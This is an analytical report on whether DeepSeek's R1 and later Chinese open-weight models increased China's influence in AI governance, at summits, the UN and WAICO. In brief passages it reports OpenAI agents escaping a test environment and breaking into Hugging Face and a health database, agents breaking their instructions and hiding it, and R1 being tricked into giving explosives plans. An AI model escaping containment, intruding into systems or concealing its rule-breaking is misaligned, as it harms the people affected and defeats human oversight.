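# Has DeepSeek's rise strengthened China's hand in international AI governance?

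## What did DeepSeek change, and how did China present it?

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, China, with ties to the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a language model that works through a problem in writing before it answers, and let anyone download it. R1 performed nearly as well as the best American models of the time, which few people outside the field had expected of a Chinese start-up.

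The release came during a slower contest over international AI governance, meaning the rules, standards and institutions through which states try to manage AI together. No single body sets these rules, which come from summits, United Nations resolutions, technical standards and national laws that other countries copy. China had campaigned since 2023 for a bigger part in writing them. Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan argue in a July 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, that R1 positioned China for leadership in this area. Other analysts think R1 mainly alarmed Western governments, and doubt that China gained overall.

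### What R1 was, and why it caused a shock

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company built its R1 model. DeepSeek started with one of its existing models, which had 671 billion parameters, the internal numbers (also called weights) that training adjusts. It gave the model questions with checkable answers, such as mathematics and coding problems, and had it write 16 attempts at each. A simple rule marked each attempt right or wrong, and training then made the attempts that beat the group's average more likely. DeepSeek gave the first version, R1-Zero, no worked solutions, yet its score on a hard American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The finished R1 scored 79.8%.

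In its release note, DeepSeek (2025) claimed performance "on par with OpenAI-o1", the leading American reasoning model. This was fair for mathematics but less so elsewhere. Guo and colleagues concede that R1 could not use tools such as search engines and had improved little at software engineering. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated that R1 trailed the best publicly available closed models by 130 days at its release, which put it roughly at the American level of mid-September 2024.

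On Monday 27 January, the chipmaker Nvidia's shares fell 17%, and it lost $589 billion in market value, more than twice the previous one-day record in US stock-market history, as The Edge Singapore reported. Fortune's *DeepSeek spells crisis for American AI companies* (2025) linked the rout to a low-cost Chinese model that could threaten American dominance. Investors had begun to doubt that every better model would need far more chips, and that US export controls, which had limited sales of the most powerful AI chips to China since October 2022, would keep Chinese companies well behind. The Wall Street analyst Dan Ives was more optimistic, arguing that cheaper AI would speed up adoption and so help Nvidia. But President Trump called R1 a "wakeup call" for American industry, according to Athrappully (2025), and by then DeepSeek's chatbot had overtaken ChatGPT as the top free app in Apple's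 store.

### The app and the weights

By the end of January, regulators in several countries were looking into how DeepSeek's app handled data, according to Michigan Public's *International regulators probe how DeepSeek is using data* (2025). Their concern about the app does not apply straightforwardly to the underlying model.

R1 is an open-weight model. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford issue brief (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), uses the term for models whose weights anyone may download, use and modify for free. Many definitions of full open source also require the training data and code. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use, and expressly permitted distillation, the training of another model on R1's outputs. It had released its previous model, V3, a month earlier with limits on redistribution and large-scale commercial use. Meinhardt and colleagues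 think users adopted the two models because they were free to adapt, cheap to run and good enough for many jobs, much more than because they were the best at everything.

The app sends users' questions to DeepSeek, whose privacy policy names the Hangzhou company as the controller of that data. The technology site BGR quoted the company's statement that it keeps the data on servers in China. People who run the weights on their own computers send DeepSeek nothing, but few individuals own hardware that can hold 671 billion parameters, so many users reach the full model through a cloud company that hosts it. The situation is less clear for apps that outside developers build on DeepSeek's platform, because the policy makes those developers responsible for their users' data.

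A government can therefore ban the app from official phones while firms in the same country offer the same model from local servers. Downloadable weights may earn China goodwill and familiarity, but they give it little leverage, because Beijing cannot switch them off or recall them once a foreign ministry has downloaded them.

### Where the models stand in late 2026

Chinese companies now make the best open-weight models, but DeepSeek no longer leads them. By Raschka's count, as of 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind the best closed model sold to the public. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

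Open models trail by more on a different measurement. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, rebuilt its main index in October so that 60% of it rests on private test sets or held-out answers, which developers cannot easily train for. The gap between the best open-weight model and the best closed one went from 3 points to 12, with Kimi K3.1 Pro at 46 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. DeepSeek's top entry scored 32, below one of Anthropic's smaller models. Sridhar Ramaswamy, who runs the cloud company Snowflake, asked whether open models had been catching up or the old tests had leaked. Even Nathan Lambert, a researcher who supports open models, thought the old ranking had overrated them, according to VnExpress' *Mô hình AI mở của Trung Quốc có thể kém hơn* (2026). The best Chinese models still appear to be some months behind the best closed ones rather than nearly level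 with them, at least outside particular tasks. Kimi did come first in one of the index's nine tests, on work in a computer terminal.

The political argument has widened with the field to include other Chinese developers. Shen (2026), in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, covered a Silicon Valley scare in July 2026 that centred on Moonshot, Kimi's developer. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, attributes China's strength to a changing group of dozens of developers. The field also includes Alibaba's Qwen models, which were in development long before R1 came out. When officials talk about "DeepSeek", they now often mean DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi together, which makes it harder to trace political effects to DeepSeek itself. A minister who signs an agreement in Shanghai in July 2026 may have Kimi or Qwen in mind, or may not be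 thinking about technology at all.

### What would count as leverage

Governance leverage is a state's ability to get other states to accept its agenda, wording, rules or institutions for AI. Having good models is distinct from having this leverage, though it may help a state gain it.

Attention is the weakest sign of influence, because ministers and newspapers can discuss Chinese models all year without giving anything up. A seat at a meeting or a say over its agenda is a stronger sign. Texts that other governments adopt and institutions that they join are stronger still, although governments sign plenty of documents that don't bind them. The strongest sign is another state changing its conduct because China wanted it to, whether by dropping a restriction, rewriting a law or reversing a vote.

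The test in each case is whether the outcome would have happened without R1. We cannot tell from timing alone, because nearly everything in Chinese AI diplomacy since January 2025 came after R1. The case that R1 mattered is stronger if the participants cite Chinese models as a reason, or if they had rejected the same proposal before. It is weaker if the proposal, its wording and its backers were already in place by the end of 2024, or if another event, such as a change of policy in Washington, explains the outcome just as well.

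China was already active in international AI governance before DeepSeek's rise. In October 2023 Xi Jinping proposed the Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles that included a greater voice for developing countries and opposition to technological monopolies. A few weeks later Chinese representatives attended the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain. China and the United States held official talks in Geneva in May 2024. According to Singer and Sheehan, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss safety, the Chinese sent mostly diplomats with other priorities, and the talks stalled.

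China had its clearest success in July 2024, when the UN General Assembly adopted China's resolution on AI capacity-building without a vote. Capacity-building here means helping poorer countries get the skills and infrastructure they need to build and use AI. At the G20 summit that November, Xi said that AI "should not be a game of rich countries", a line that The Diplomat's *Is China Building the Future of AI Governance Through Open-Source Modeling?* cited as typical of the campaign. In December, China and Zambia convened a Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building, a caucus of UN member states that they co-chair.

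Before most diplomats had heard of DeepSeek, China already had a seat, an adopted text and the beginnings of a coalition. But too few others believed it could deliver what it promised. ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 had shown that Chinese developers were behind, and an offer to share AI with the world is less convincing from a country that is still catching up. R1 could plausibly have made that offer more credible.

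### How China told the story

Chinese state media were using R1 to make a political case within three weeks of its release. On 10 February 2025, as the Paris AI summit opened, Global Times' *Hope Paris summit opens a new chapter in global AI cooperation* (2025) credited DeepSeek with a new path that combined low-cost computing with open source and broke the old pattern of heavy investment and closed models. It described the excitement over the company as a sign of "China shouldering responsibility", and called attempts to preserve hegemony through technological monopolies a "stumbling block". The implied lesson for export controls was that withholding chips will not stop China if it can build near the frontier on a small budget.

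R1 is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Singer and Sheehan write that the first controls had only a modest effect, because Chinese companies had stockpiled chips and Nvidia designed new ones that complied with the rules. R1 therefore cannot show what effective controls would do. Even DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the embargo on advanced chips. A year later, Singer and Sheehan noted that a shortage of high-end chips might be delaying R1's successor.

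By 2026 the emphasis had shifted from defiance to generosity. People's Daily's *Beyond Sputnik* (2026), published on 13 July, rejects the comparison between R1 and the Soviet satellite that set off the space race. It argues that advanced technology exists "to deliver public goods for all humanity, not to outcompete rival powers", and that chip restrictions widen the digital divide. The article illustrates the "DeepSeek ethos" with remarks that Xi made in 2022 and 2023, well before the model existed. This matters for the causal test because the doctrine came first and People's Daily fitted DeepSeek to it afterwards.

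The boldest version concerns rule-making. In July 2026, Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that the new World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body with 29 founding members, was "an important milestone in the history of AI development". Djoomart Otorbaev, a former prime minister of Kyrgyzstan, linked this to China's models in *From technology challenger to rule maker* (2026), published in the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review. He wrote that Xi "seeks to convert these technological achievements into institutional influence". But he credits Kimi K3 with making the strategy credible, and gives DeepSeek little more than a sentence, for having shown that training could be cheap.

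Some observers outside the state press partly agree. A May 2025 article in The Diplomat argued that open models position China as a credible promoter of alternative norms, but gave as reasons for doubt that DeepSeek had kept key details of its training data hidden and must comply with Chinese law.

Some people in China are cautious as well. Xi himself warned a Politburo study session in 2025 that AI could bring unprecedented risks and challenges. Guo and colleagues rate R1's built-in safety as moderate, about equal to that of an OpenAI model from May 2024, and acknowledge that users can trick it into producing dangerous material such as plans for making explosives. They also acknowledge that anyone can retrain a public model in ways that weaken its protections, which is hard to reconcile with the picture of open weights as a pure public good.

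The bluntest warning against overconfidence is Huxiu's *中美大模型2026年差距判断* (2026), in which the commentator Wang Lingyi judged in June 2026 that Chinese models had nearly caught up in open releases, Chinese-language use and cost, but still lost track during long, complicated tasks. Wang expected complex coding agents to need another one or two years, and steady adoption by companies worldwide to take another two to four, with political compliance and trust as the main obstacles. Money is a further constraint. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* compares Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion in three years with the $650 billion that four American companies intend to spend in 2026 alone.

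### Singer and Sheehan's "Crossroads Era"

Singer and Sheehan place R1 in a longer history of Chinese AI policy, which they argue is driven by the leadership's confidence in the country's technology and the state of its economy. Beijing tightens control when both are strong and loosens it when both are weak. In the early 2020s, when Chinese firms dominated facial recognition and the economy grew 8.4% in 2021, regulators imposed rules on algorithms and cracked down on the big technology companies. After ChatGPT appeared and growth fell to 3.1%, officials softened a draft regulation that would have required all of a model's training data to be true and accurate.

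R1 broke the pattern because confidence returned while the economy stayed weak. Singer and Sheehan call the period since then the "Crossroads Era" and find signs of both impulses. Local governments and state-owned firms rushed to deploy DeepSeek's models, while venture funding for Chinese AI start-ups fell by almost half in a year. Provincial authorities reportedly screened DeepSeek's potential investors, some of its staff reportedly handed over their passports, and Beijing adopted rules on labelling AI-generated content.

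They base their case for Chinese leadership abroad on the quality of China's models. They reason that once these systems compete at the frontier, the way China regulates them will shape standards and governance frameworks everywhere. They also see China paying more serious attention to extreme risks. Sixteen Chinese companies made safety commitments around the time of R1's release, similar to those international firms made in Seoul in 2024, and a Chinese counterpart to the Western AI safety institutes followed within weeks.

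There is good evidence that confidence rose within China. The claim that this gives China more influence over other states is mostly inference, and open weights complicate it. Chinese labelling rules apply to services in China, so they don't bind a company in Nairobi that runs Moonshot's Kimi model on its own machines, though the model retains whatever Moonshot trained into it.

The tension at home also matters abroad because China's offer to the world depends on companies continuing to give their best models away. A state that treats their engineers' knowledge as a possible state secret may come to view those releases less favourably. Meinhardt and colleagues warn that government support for open models is not guaranteed to last. It had not visibly lapsed by 4 November 2026, when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

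## Did DeepSeek give China more influence at AI summits and the United Nations?

The first test was the AI Action Summit, which France hosted in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, three weeks after R1's release. It was the third in the series of government meetings that began at Bletchley Park.

### Paris, February 2025

China sent Zhang Guoqing, a vice-premier and Politburo member, to the Paris AI Action Summit as Xi Jinping's special representative. A vice-minister of science and technology had led its delegation to Bletchley in 2023, without that title, according to Geopolitechs' *China's Vice Premier ZHANG Guoqing will attend Paris AI Action Summit* (2025). Dang's *Chinese Vice-Premier Zhang Guoqing to attend Paris AI summit* reported Zhang's trip alongside the shock over DeepSeek, and the higher rank might seem to be a result of R1.

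Lin Jian, the foreign ministry spokesman who announced the trip on 7 February, tied it to Xi's visit to France in May 2024, when the two governments issued a joint statement on AI and global governance. China said then that it was willing to take part in the summit France would host in 2025. So China would very probably have attended even if DeepSeek had not released R1.

Beijing announced the envoy's rank only after the DeepSeek shock, so R1 may have encouraged the choice. Protocol may also have played a part, since the United States was sending its vice-president. Xinhua's *China willing to promote AI development with other countries* (2025) reports that President Macron thanked Xi for sending a special representative. Zhang was also an obvious candidate, as he was the vice-premier responsible for industry and information technology and had toured AI companies such as iFlytek in 2024.

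His offer was modest. He restated the principles of Xi's 2023 initiative, called for deeper cooperation on innovation, and invited software developers from around the world to a conference in Shanghai later that month. Xinhua's account of the speech mentions no money, computing power or new institution.

Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, made a fuller case for open source at a side event run by the Tony Blair Institute. She spoke alongside Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who led the International AI Safety Report. According to Tsinghua CISS's *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025), she said that Chinese academics and companies consider open source good for safety despite its risks, because it helps people find and fix weaknesses quickly. She was more worried that some large companies' models are completely opaque. Bengio thought that bad actors could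 misuse open models, though he accepted that openness makes problems easier to spot.

R1 surely helped this argument by giving China a strong open model to point to. But Fu's published remarks do not name DeepSeek, and China had already taken this position at Bletchley, where Vice-Minister Wu Zhaohui called for making AI available to the public on open-source terms.

Also in Paris, the China AI Development and Safety Association introduced itself to foreign governments and researchers. Britain, the United States and several other countries had set up AI safety institutes, state bodies that test advanced models and study their risks, and people kept asking why China had none. Fu answered that China preferred a network so that its many ministries, institutes and companies could all take part. At the association's own event on 11 February, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University called it China's equivalent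 of those institutes, responsible for representing China in talks with them.

DeepSeek had a small part in this. The Institute for AI International Governance's *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025) names universities, academies and research laboratories as members, but not DeepSeek. Xue presented the association as a way to carry out the 2023 initiative. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, cited DeepSeek at the event as a leader in building and running large models cheaply.

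Duncan Cass-Beggs of the Canadian think tank CIGI, who also spoke there, gave a better reason to think that R1 mattered. He argued that preventing extreme risks, such as loss of control over AI, depends mainly on coordination among the major countries with the most advanced technology. If he is right, other governments will find it harder to exclude a country with models near the frontier, whatever they think of its politics.

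### Vance's speech and the declaration

US Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety. He warned that heavy regulation could kill a young industry, criticised European rules that burden American technology companies, and promised that American AI would remain the world's standard. He also warned against cheap, subsidised technology from authoritarian states, citing surveillance cameras and 5G equipment, examples that pointed to China. Countries that partner with such regimes, he said, chain themselves to an authoritarian master.

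The summit ended with a Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet. Table.Media's *AI summit in Paris* (2025) reported that China was one of over 60 countries that signed this non-binding text. The United States and Britain did not sign it. The British government thought the statement was too vague about global governance and said too little about national security.

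Chinese influence is hard to find in the wording. The signatories wanted AI to be "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". The phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" also appears in the title of a UN resolution that the United States sponsored in March 2024. The signatories also made narrowing digital divides a priority, which is a favourite Chinese theme but one shared by most developing countries and the UN secretariat. China could sign comfortably because the text resembled what many governments already said. That is weaker evidence of leverage than if the text had included a phrase that China had proposed and others had resisted.

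China signed the declaration at Bletchley alongside the United States and Britain, and its signature did little to set it apart. China also signed in Paris, but this time the United States refused, and Table.Media's headline was "China shows signs of cooperation". R1 may have made reporters more interested in the Chinese delegation. But China looked good in contrast to Vance, and would have done so even if DeepSeek had released nothing.

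The next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, adds little evidence of Chinese influence. India, the host, has its own ambition to speak for developing countries and little reason to promote China's. The American position had not softened. On the last day, while delegates were waiting for a joint leaders' statement, President Trump's science and technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026).

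### The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue

China has long preferred the United Nations to invitation-only summits because every country has a seat there and developing countries are a majority. Two new UN bodies for AI have given China more opportunities to influence AI governance.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who assess the evidence on AI's capabilities and risks. One co-chair is from a developed country and the other from a developing country, according to Radio Rebelde's *Artificial Intelligence Joins UN Agenda as a Global Governance Priority*. Bengio is one of the co-chairs. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments, companies and other groups, starting in Geneva in July 2026 and moving to New York in 2027. Its subjects include safe development, the compatibility of national rules and the lack of AI capacity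 in poorer countries, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*.

UN members agreed to set up both bodies when they adopted the Global Digital Compact, a broad agreement on digital policy, in September 2024, four months before DeepSeek released R1. Spain and Costa Rica then led the negotiations over the details, and the General Assembly created the bodies by resolution in August 2025. R1 therefore cannot explain why the bodies exist or what their basic purpose is.

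China's requests were fairly general. Before the Paris summit, Lin Jian said that China hoped to advance the Compact. In September 2025, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu asked countries to support the UN as the "main channel" for global AI governance, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025). In spring 2026, China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told China and Zambia's Group of Friends that global governance must keep up with the technology, according to *Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong* (Fu, 2026).

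China got a good part of this. The Dialogue is open to every state, and its agenda includes capacity-building, the subject of China's own 2024 resolution. The rule on co-chairs also fits China's demand for a greater voice for developing countries, though those countries have sought such parity at the UN for decades and did not get the idea from China. But the panel only gives advice and the Dialogue is a place for discussion, so neither can make binding rules. Even a very successful week in Geneva would only give China an audience for its views.

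The United States had supported the Compact under President Biden, but the Trump administration turned against this kind of project. On 24 September 2025, the day before the Dialogue's launch, Kratsios told the Security Council that his government rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. American opposition helps China by making it the most powerful supporter of the UN process. But a global forum that lacks the support of the country with the strongest models has less to offer everyone, including China.

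### The Security Council, 23 September 2026

The clearest chance for DeepSeek itself to enter the diplomacy came a year later, when France held the presidency of the Security Council, the UN's 15-member body for peace and security, and called a high-level meeting on AI. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes it as the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control. In July, AI agents built by OpenAI had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, the American company that hosts many of the world's open models. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had also got into a government health database.

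On 22 September Reuters reported that DeepSeek was expected to address the UN Security Council. *DeepSeek to brief UN Security Council on AI risks this week* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed the report, saying that DeepSeek and several other Chinese companies, including Moonshot, had been invited. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was not expected to attend, and one source warned that plans could still change. Global Times treated the news as a success. In *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* (Zhang, 2026), Chinese experts said the invitations underscored the growing role of Chinese firms in global discussions on AI.

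In the end, neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot spoke. On the eve of the meeting, a French official listed four speakers: Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face (The Brussels Times, 2026, *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday*). *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026), published during the meeting, lists the same four. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026) also names only those four, although it comes from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, which would have had every reason to mention a Chinese speaker. It is unclear whether the Chinese companies declined, Beijing kept them away or the organisers changed their minds. The reason matters because a company that declines to speak is in a stronger position than one that loses its chance to.

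Bengio opened by describing AI agents that had broken their instructions and tried to hide it. He rejected the companies' claim that competition forces them to hurry, and asked for a shared definition of AI incidents and a common reporting system. Altman called for international standards to measure what models can do. Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and ways to verify that states comply. These proposals came from a Canadian scientist and two American executives, and all the proposals would require China's cooperation.

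Delangue came closest to putting Chinese AI on the agenda. Reuters' *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026) reported that he told the Council Hugging Face had used a Chinese model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents because it had fewer restrictions than comparable American tools. He also argued for more open-source AI, saying the greatest danger was an "asymmetry" between a few companies or countries and everyone else, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). His testimony was favorable to China, but a model that helps a company under attack because it refuses less may also help the attacker, which was Bengio's worry in Paris.

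The governments then gave their positions. Kratsios said that worries about control were no reason to pause AI's development or constrain it with a "new global governance structure". *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reported that he instead offered partners a share in the benefits. He accepted discussion, but the Center on International Cooperation quotes his warning that it must not "drift toward global governance".

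Fu Cong argued nearly the opposite. He warned against major powers using their lead in AI to pursue "digital hegemony" and said the technology should be "a shared asset for all humanity", according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). China also asked for more open-source cooperation and said technology companies should submit to public oversight.

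Many governments wanted more international governance than Washington did, and the two that pushed hardest for common rules that day, France and Britain, were American allies. The countries therefore did not simply divide into an American and a Chinese camp. France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, urged countries to write common rules within the UN. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, promised to put the control of AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 and to seek a single set of global standards. Russia's deputy ambassador wanted humans to stay in control of AI but thought that each state should decide how, which might seem surprising from China's usual partner.

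### A voice that others had to hear, or an empty chair?

Some would say that DeepSeek made China a participant that others could no longer ignore. The invitations are the best evidence for this. When the UN Security Council first discussed AI, in July 2023, the company it heard from was Anthropic. Three years later Chinese companies were also invited, and DeepSeek probably would not have been among them without R1. Moonshot's invitation suggests that the organisers were interested in China's leading developers as a group, but R1 did a lot to draw the world's attention to that group.

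An invitation is still a minor form of influence, and the comparison with 2023 fits this view poorly. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences spoke at that first meeting (China Daily, 2023). China thus had an expert among the outside speakers 18 months before R1, when its models were well behind, but had none in September 2026, when its models were far better known.

The rival explanation is that China gained influence because the United States stepped back. R1 came out on the day that Donald Trump returned to office, so any change in China's standing since then could be due to either event. American policy has changed more than China's message, however. In December 2024 the United States convened the Security Council's second formal meeting on AI, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). Fu Cong told that meeting that AI was "not a cake for a small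 group of people", as Zhang (2024), *China's envoy*, reported in China Daily. His 2026 speech made the same complaint. By then, the United States had gone from sponsoring UN resolutions on AI to rejecting global governance outright.

This second explanation accounts for more of what happened in Paris and at the UN. China mostly repeated what it had said in 2023 and 2024, in forums that others had designed before R1, and it looked better because the United States had reversed its position. There is little sign that China persuaded any reluctant government. Other countries also stepped in where the United States had pulled back. France convened two of the main meetings, and Britain is preparing the next major effort.

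But the United States has not left every negotiation. While Kratsios was rejecting global governance in New York, Xi was on his way to Washington, where the two governments then agreed a narrow arrangement on AI incidents. American absence cannot explain that agreement, and the United States would have had no need to discuss such incidents with China if it considered Chinese AI unimportant. China's technical strength, to which DeepSeek contributed, therefore probably mattered more there than at any of the larger meetings.

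## Have Chinese open-weight models won China political support in the Global South?

China has courted developing countries more directly than any other audience, and people who expected R1 to help Beijing politically mostly expected it to help there. In February 2025, Sim reported in the South China Morning Post article *DeepSeek may give China the soft power edge it's looking for* that observers saw a potentially huge boost to China's soft power. One professor had called DeepSeek a "gift to the developing world". Stephen Minas, who teaches law at Peking University, argued that poorer countries could learn from an open model and build on it.

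Tobias Feakin made a fuller version of the case in *DeepSeek's Disruption*, a 2025 commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI. He argued that high costs had held back AI in Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia, so a country that offers it cheaply becomes the preferred partner there. If DeepSeek's models then become embedded in finance, logistics and government, he argued, China will shape the standards those sectors follow.

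Adoption is supposed to win support for Chinese rules by creating dependence or goodwill. Dependence is doubtful for open-weight models. A ministry that buys a Huawei network needs Huawei to maintain it, but one that downloads R1 can switch to another free model whenever a better one appears. Goodwill is more plausible, though harder to measure.

### Who uses the models

Adoption of Chinese chatbots rose after R1's release. Wang and Siler-Evans (2026), in RAND's *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets*, compared visits to the websites of American and Chinese chatbots in more than a hundred countries. The Chinese share rose from 3% to 13% in the two months after the release. DeepSeek almost certainly caused this increase, which followed the release more closely than most other effects considered here. But web visits don't include the use of phone apps or of models people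 run on their own machines.

*Global AI Adoption in 2025* (Microsoft, 2026) estimated that DeepSeek's use in Africa was two to four times the level in other regions. The estimate was based on anonymised data from Microsoft's own products, adjusted for each country's devices and internet access. DeepSeek also did well in Russia, Belarus and Cuba, which all later joined China's new AI organisation. This is weak support for Feakin's argument, because the same disputes with Washington that led American companies to restrict or withhold their services in these countries had already pushed their governments towards Beijing.

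Downloads are a better measure of developers' choices. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) reports that Chinese models had about 17% of Hugging Face downloads over the year to August 2025, and American models just under 16%. Download counts don't show how many people use a model, however, because one company's servers may fetch the same file thousands of times, and a single download may serve a whole university.

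All three measurements end in 2025, before Moonshot released Kimi K3, so they probably understate China's current position. They also count people and machines rather than governments, and ordinary DeepSeek users don't decide how their countries vote at the United Nations.

### Censorship has not put users off

DeepSeek and other Chinese companies have built models that compete on the world market despite political censorship, Wenhao Ma reported in ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* (March 2026). Many people had expected censorship to keep Chinese models out of foreign markets. When the Chinese search company Baidu launched its Ernie Bot in 2023, critics predicted that restrictions on what it could discuss would hold it back. But most people want help with code, translation or homework, and may never ask about Chinese politics.

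DeepSeek's models are censored, and part of the censorship is in the weights. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) describes the Chinese standard TC260-003, under which developers must check 4,000 items from each source of training data and reject the source if more than 5% contain "illegal and negative" information. DeepSeek's models refuse to discuss the killings around Tiananmen Square on 4 June 1989 and repeat Beijing's position on Taiwan. Wong and Fedasiuk add that the political slant remains in copies that researchers have downloaded and stripped of basic filters.

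Further training can change this. The American company Perplexity retrained R1 in February 2025 to answer questions the original avoided, and published the result. But retraining takes money and skill, which the countries that most need a free model are least likely to have.

Ma's finding removes an objection to the first step of the soft-power argument but gives little support to the later steps. If people can use a Chinese model without noticing its politics, using it probably won't make them agree with those politics.

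### What China proposed in July 2025

Premier Li Qiang presented the Global AI Governance Action Plan at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, six months after DeepSeek released R1. The full text, reproduced in the Chinese Consulate General in Düsseldorf's *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), has 13 points, three of which matter most here.

In Point 5, China calls for cross-border open-source communities, safety guidelines for them, and wider sharing of technical documents. It limits this to the "open flow of non-sensitive technology resources", which leaves each government free to decide what is sensitive. Point 11 makes the UN the "main channel" and supports its new scientific panel and Global Dialogue. In Point 12, China asks the leading AI countries to help developing ones through shared infrastructure, joint laboratories, training, common datasets, and platforms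 for recognising each other's safety assessments.

The plan contains no budget, deadlines or binding duties, and it names no company. Its points about the UN and capacity building repeat what China was saying before R1.

### WAICO, from proposal to treaty

At the same conference, Li proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization. Basu's Carnegie Endowment essay *China's Pivot on Global AI* (2026) describes the proposal as light on logistical and administrative detail. Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) recounts the diplomacy that followed, which included Xi's attendance at the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in South Korea that November. In June 2026, officials were still inviting countries to join. Before the signing ceremony on 16 July 2026, no country had formally announced that it would join, according to Stan's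 *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026).

Twenty-nine countries, including China, signed that day. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes an independent intergovernmental body based in Shanghai that will uphold the purposes of the UN Charter, take a "people-centered approach" and promote beneficial, safe and fair AI. Xinhua's summary mentions no voting rules, budget or obligations. MLex's *Indonesia joins global AI cooperation organization as founding member* (2026) reports that Indonesia's government said the body deals with civilian AI, so military uses appear to be outside its remit.

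WAICO is not part of the UN, although Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him calling it a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative. His remark was friendly, but it also traces WAICO to an idea older than R1.

Xi's offer to members was more concrete than anything China had brought to Paris. Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reported that he promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, cooperation centres with regional groups such as the African Union, and an AI weather-warning system called Mazu in 30 countries. If the 28 other founders shared the places equally, each would get about 36 a year. China's planning agency published an eight-point action plan on the same day. Trivium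 China's *New Action Plan details China's Global South AI push* (2026) calls it "unmistakably the new body's to-do list", although the plan does not name WAICO.

Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica also signed at the end of July, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By mid-August there were 38 members.

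The organisation has been slower to deliver. On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official at the planning agency, said that China was still working to get it operating and hoped to produce practical results soon. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratified the agreement three days later. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said on 9 November that China was the first to do so, so none of the other 37 members had ratified it in the first three and a half months.

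China has published a progress report on capacity-building, which Guo discussed in People's Daily Online's *China welcomes more countries to explore pathways for AI capacity-building cooperation* (2026). The report covers a 2024 action plan, so what China has delivered under that plan cannot count as WAICO's work. Bilal Habib Qazi, an analyst in Islamabad who welcomed WAICO, wrote in Asia Times (2026) that the harder test was whether the training, centres and technology would arrive at the promised scale.

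### Were the signatories already China's partners?

The founders of the World AI Cooperation Organization include China, Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, South Africa, Kenya, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan, as well as smaller states such as Laos, Lesotho and Nicaragua (Starr, *Five Asean countries join China-led AI group*, 2026). Xinhua also lists Pakistan. No major Western economy joined (Lingua Sinica, *China and 28 Nations Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026).

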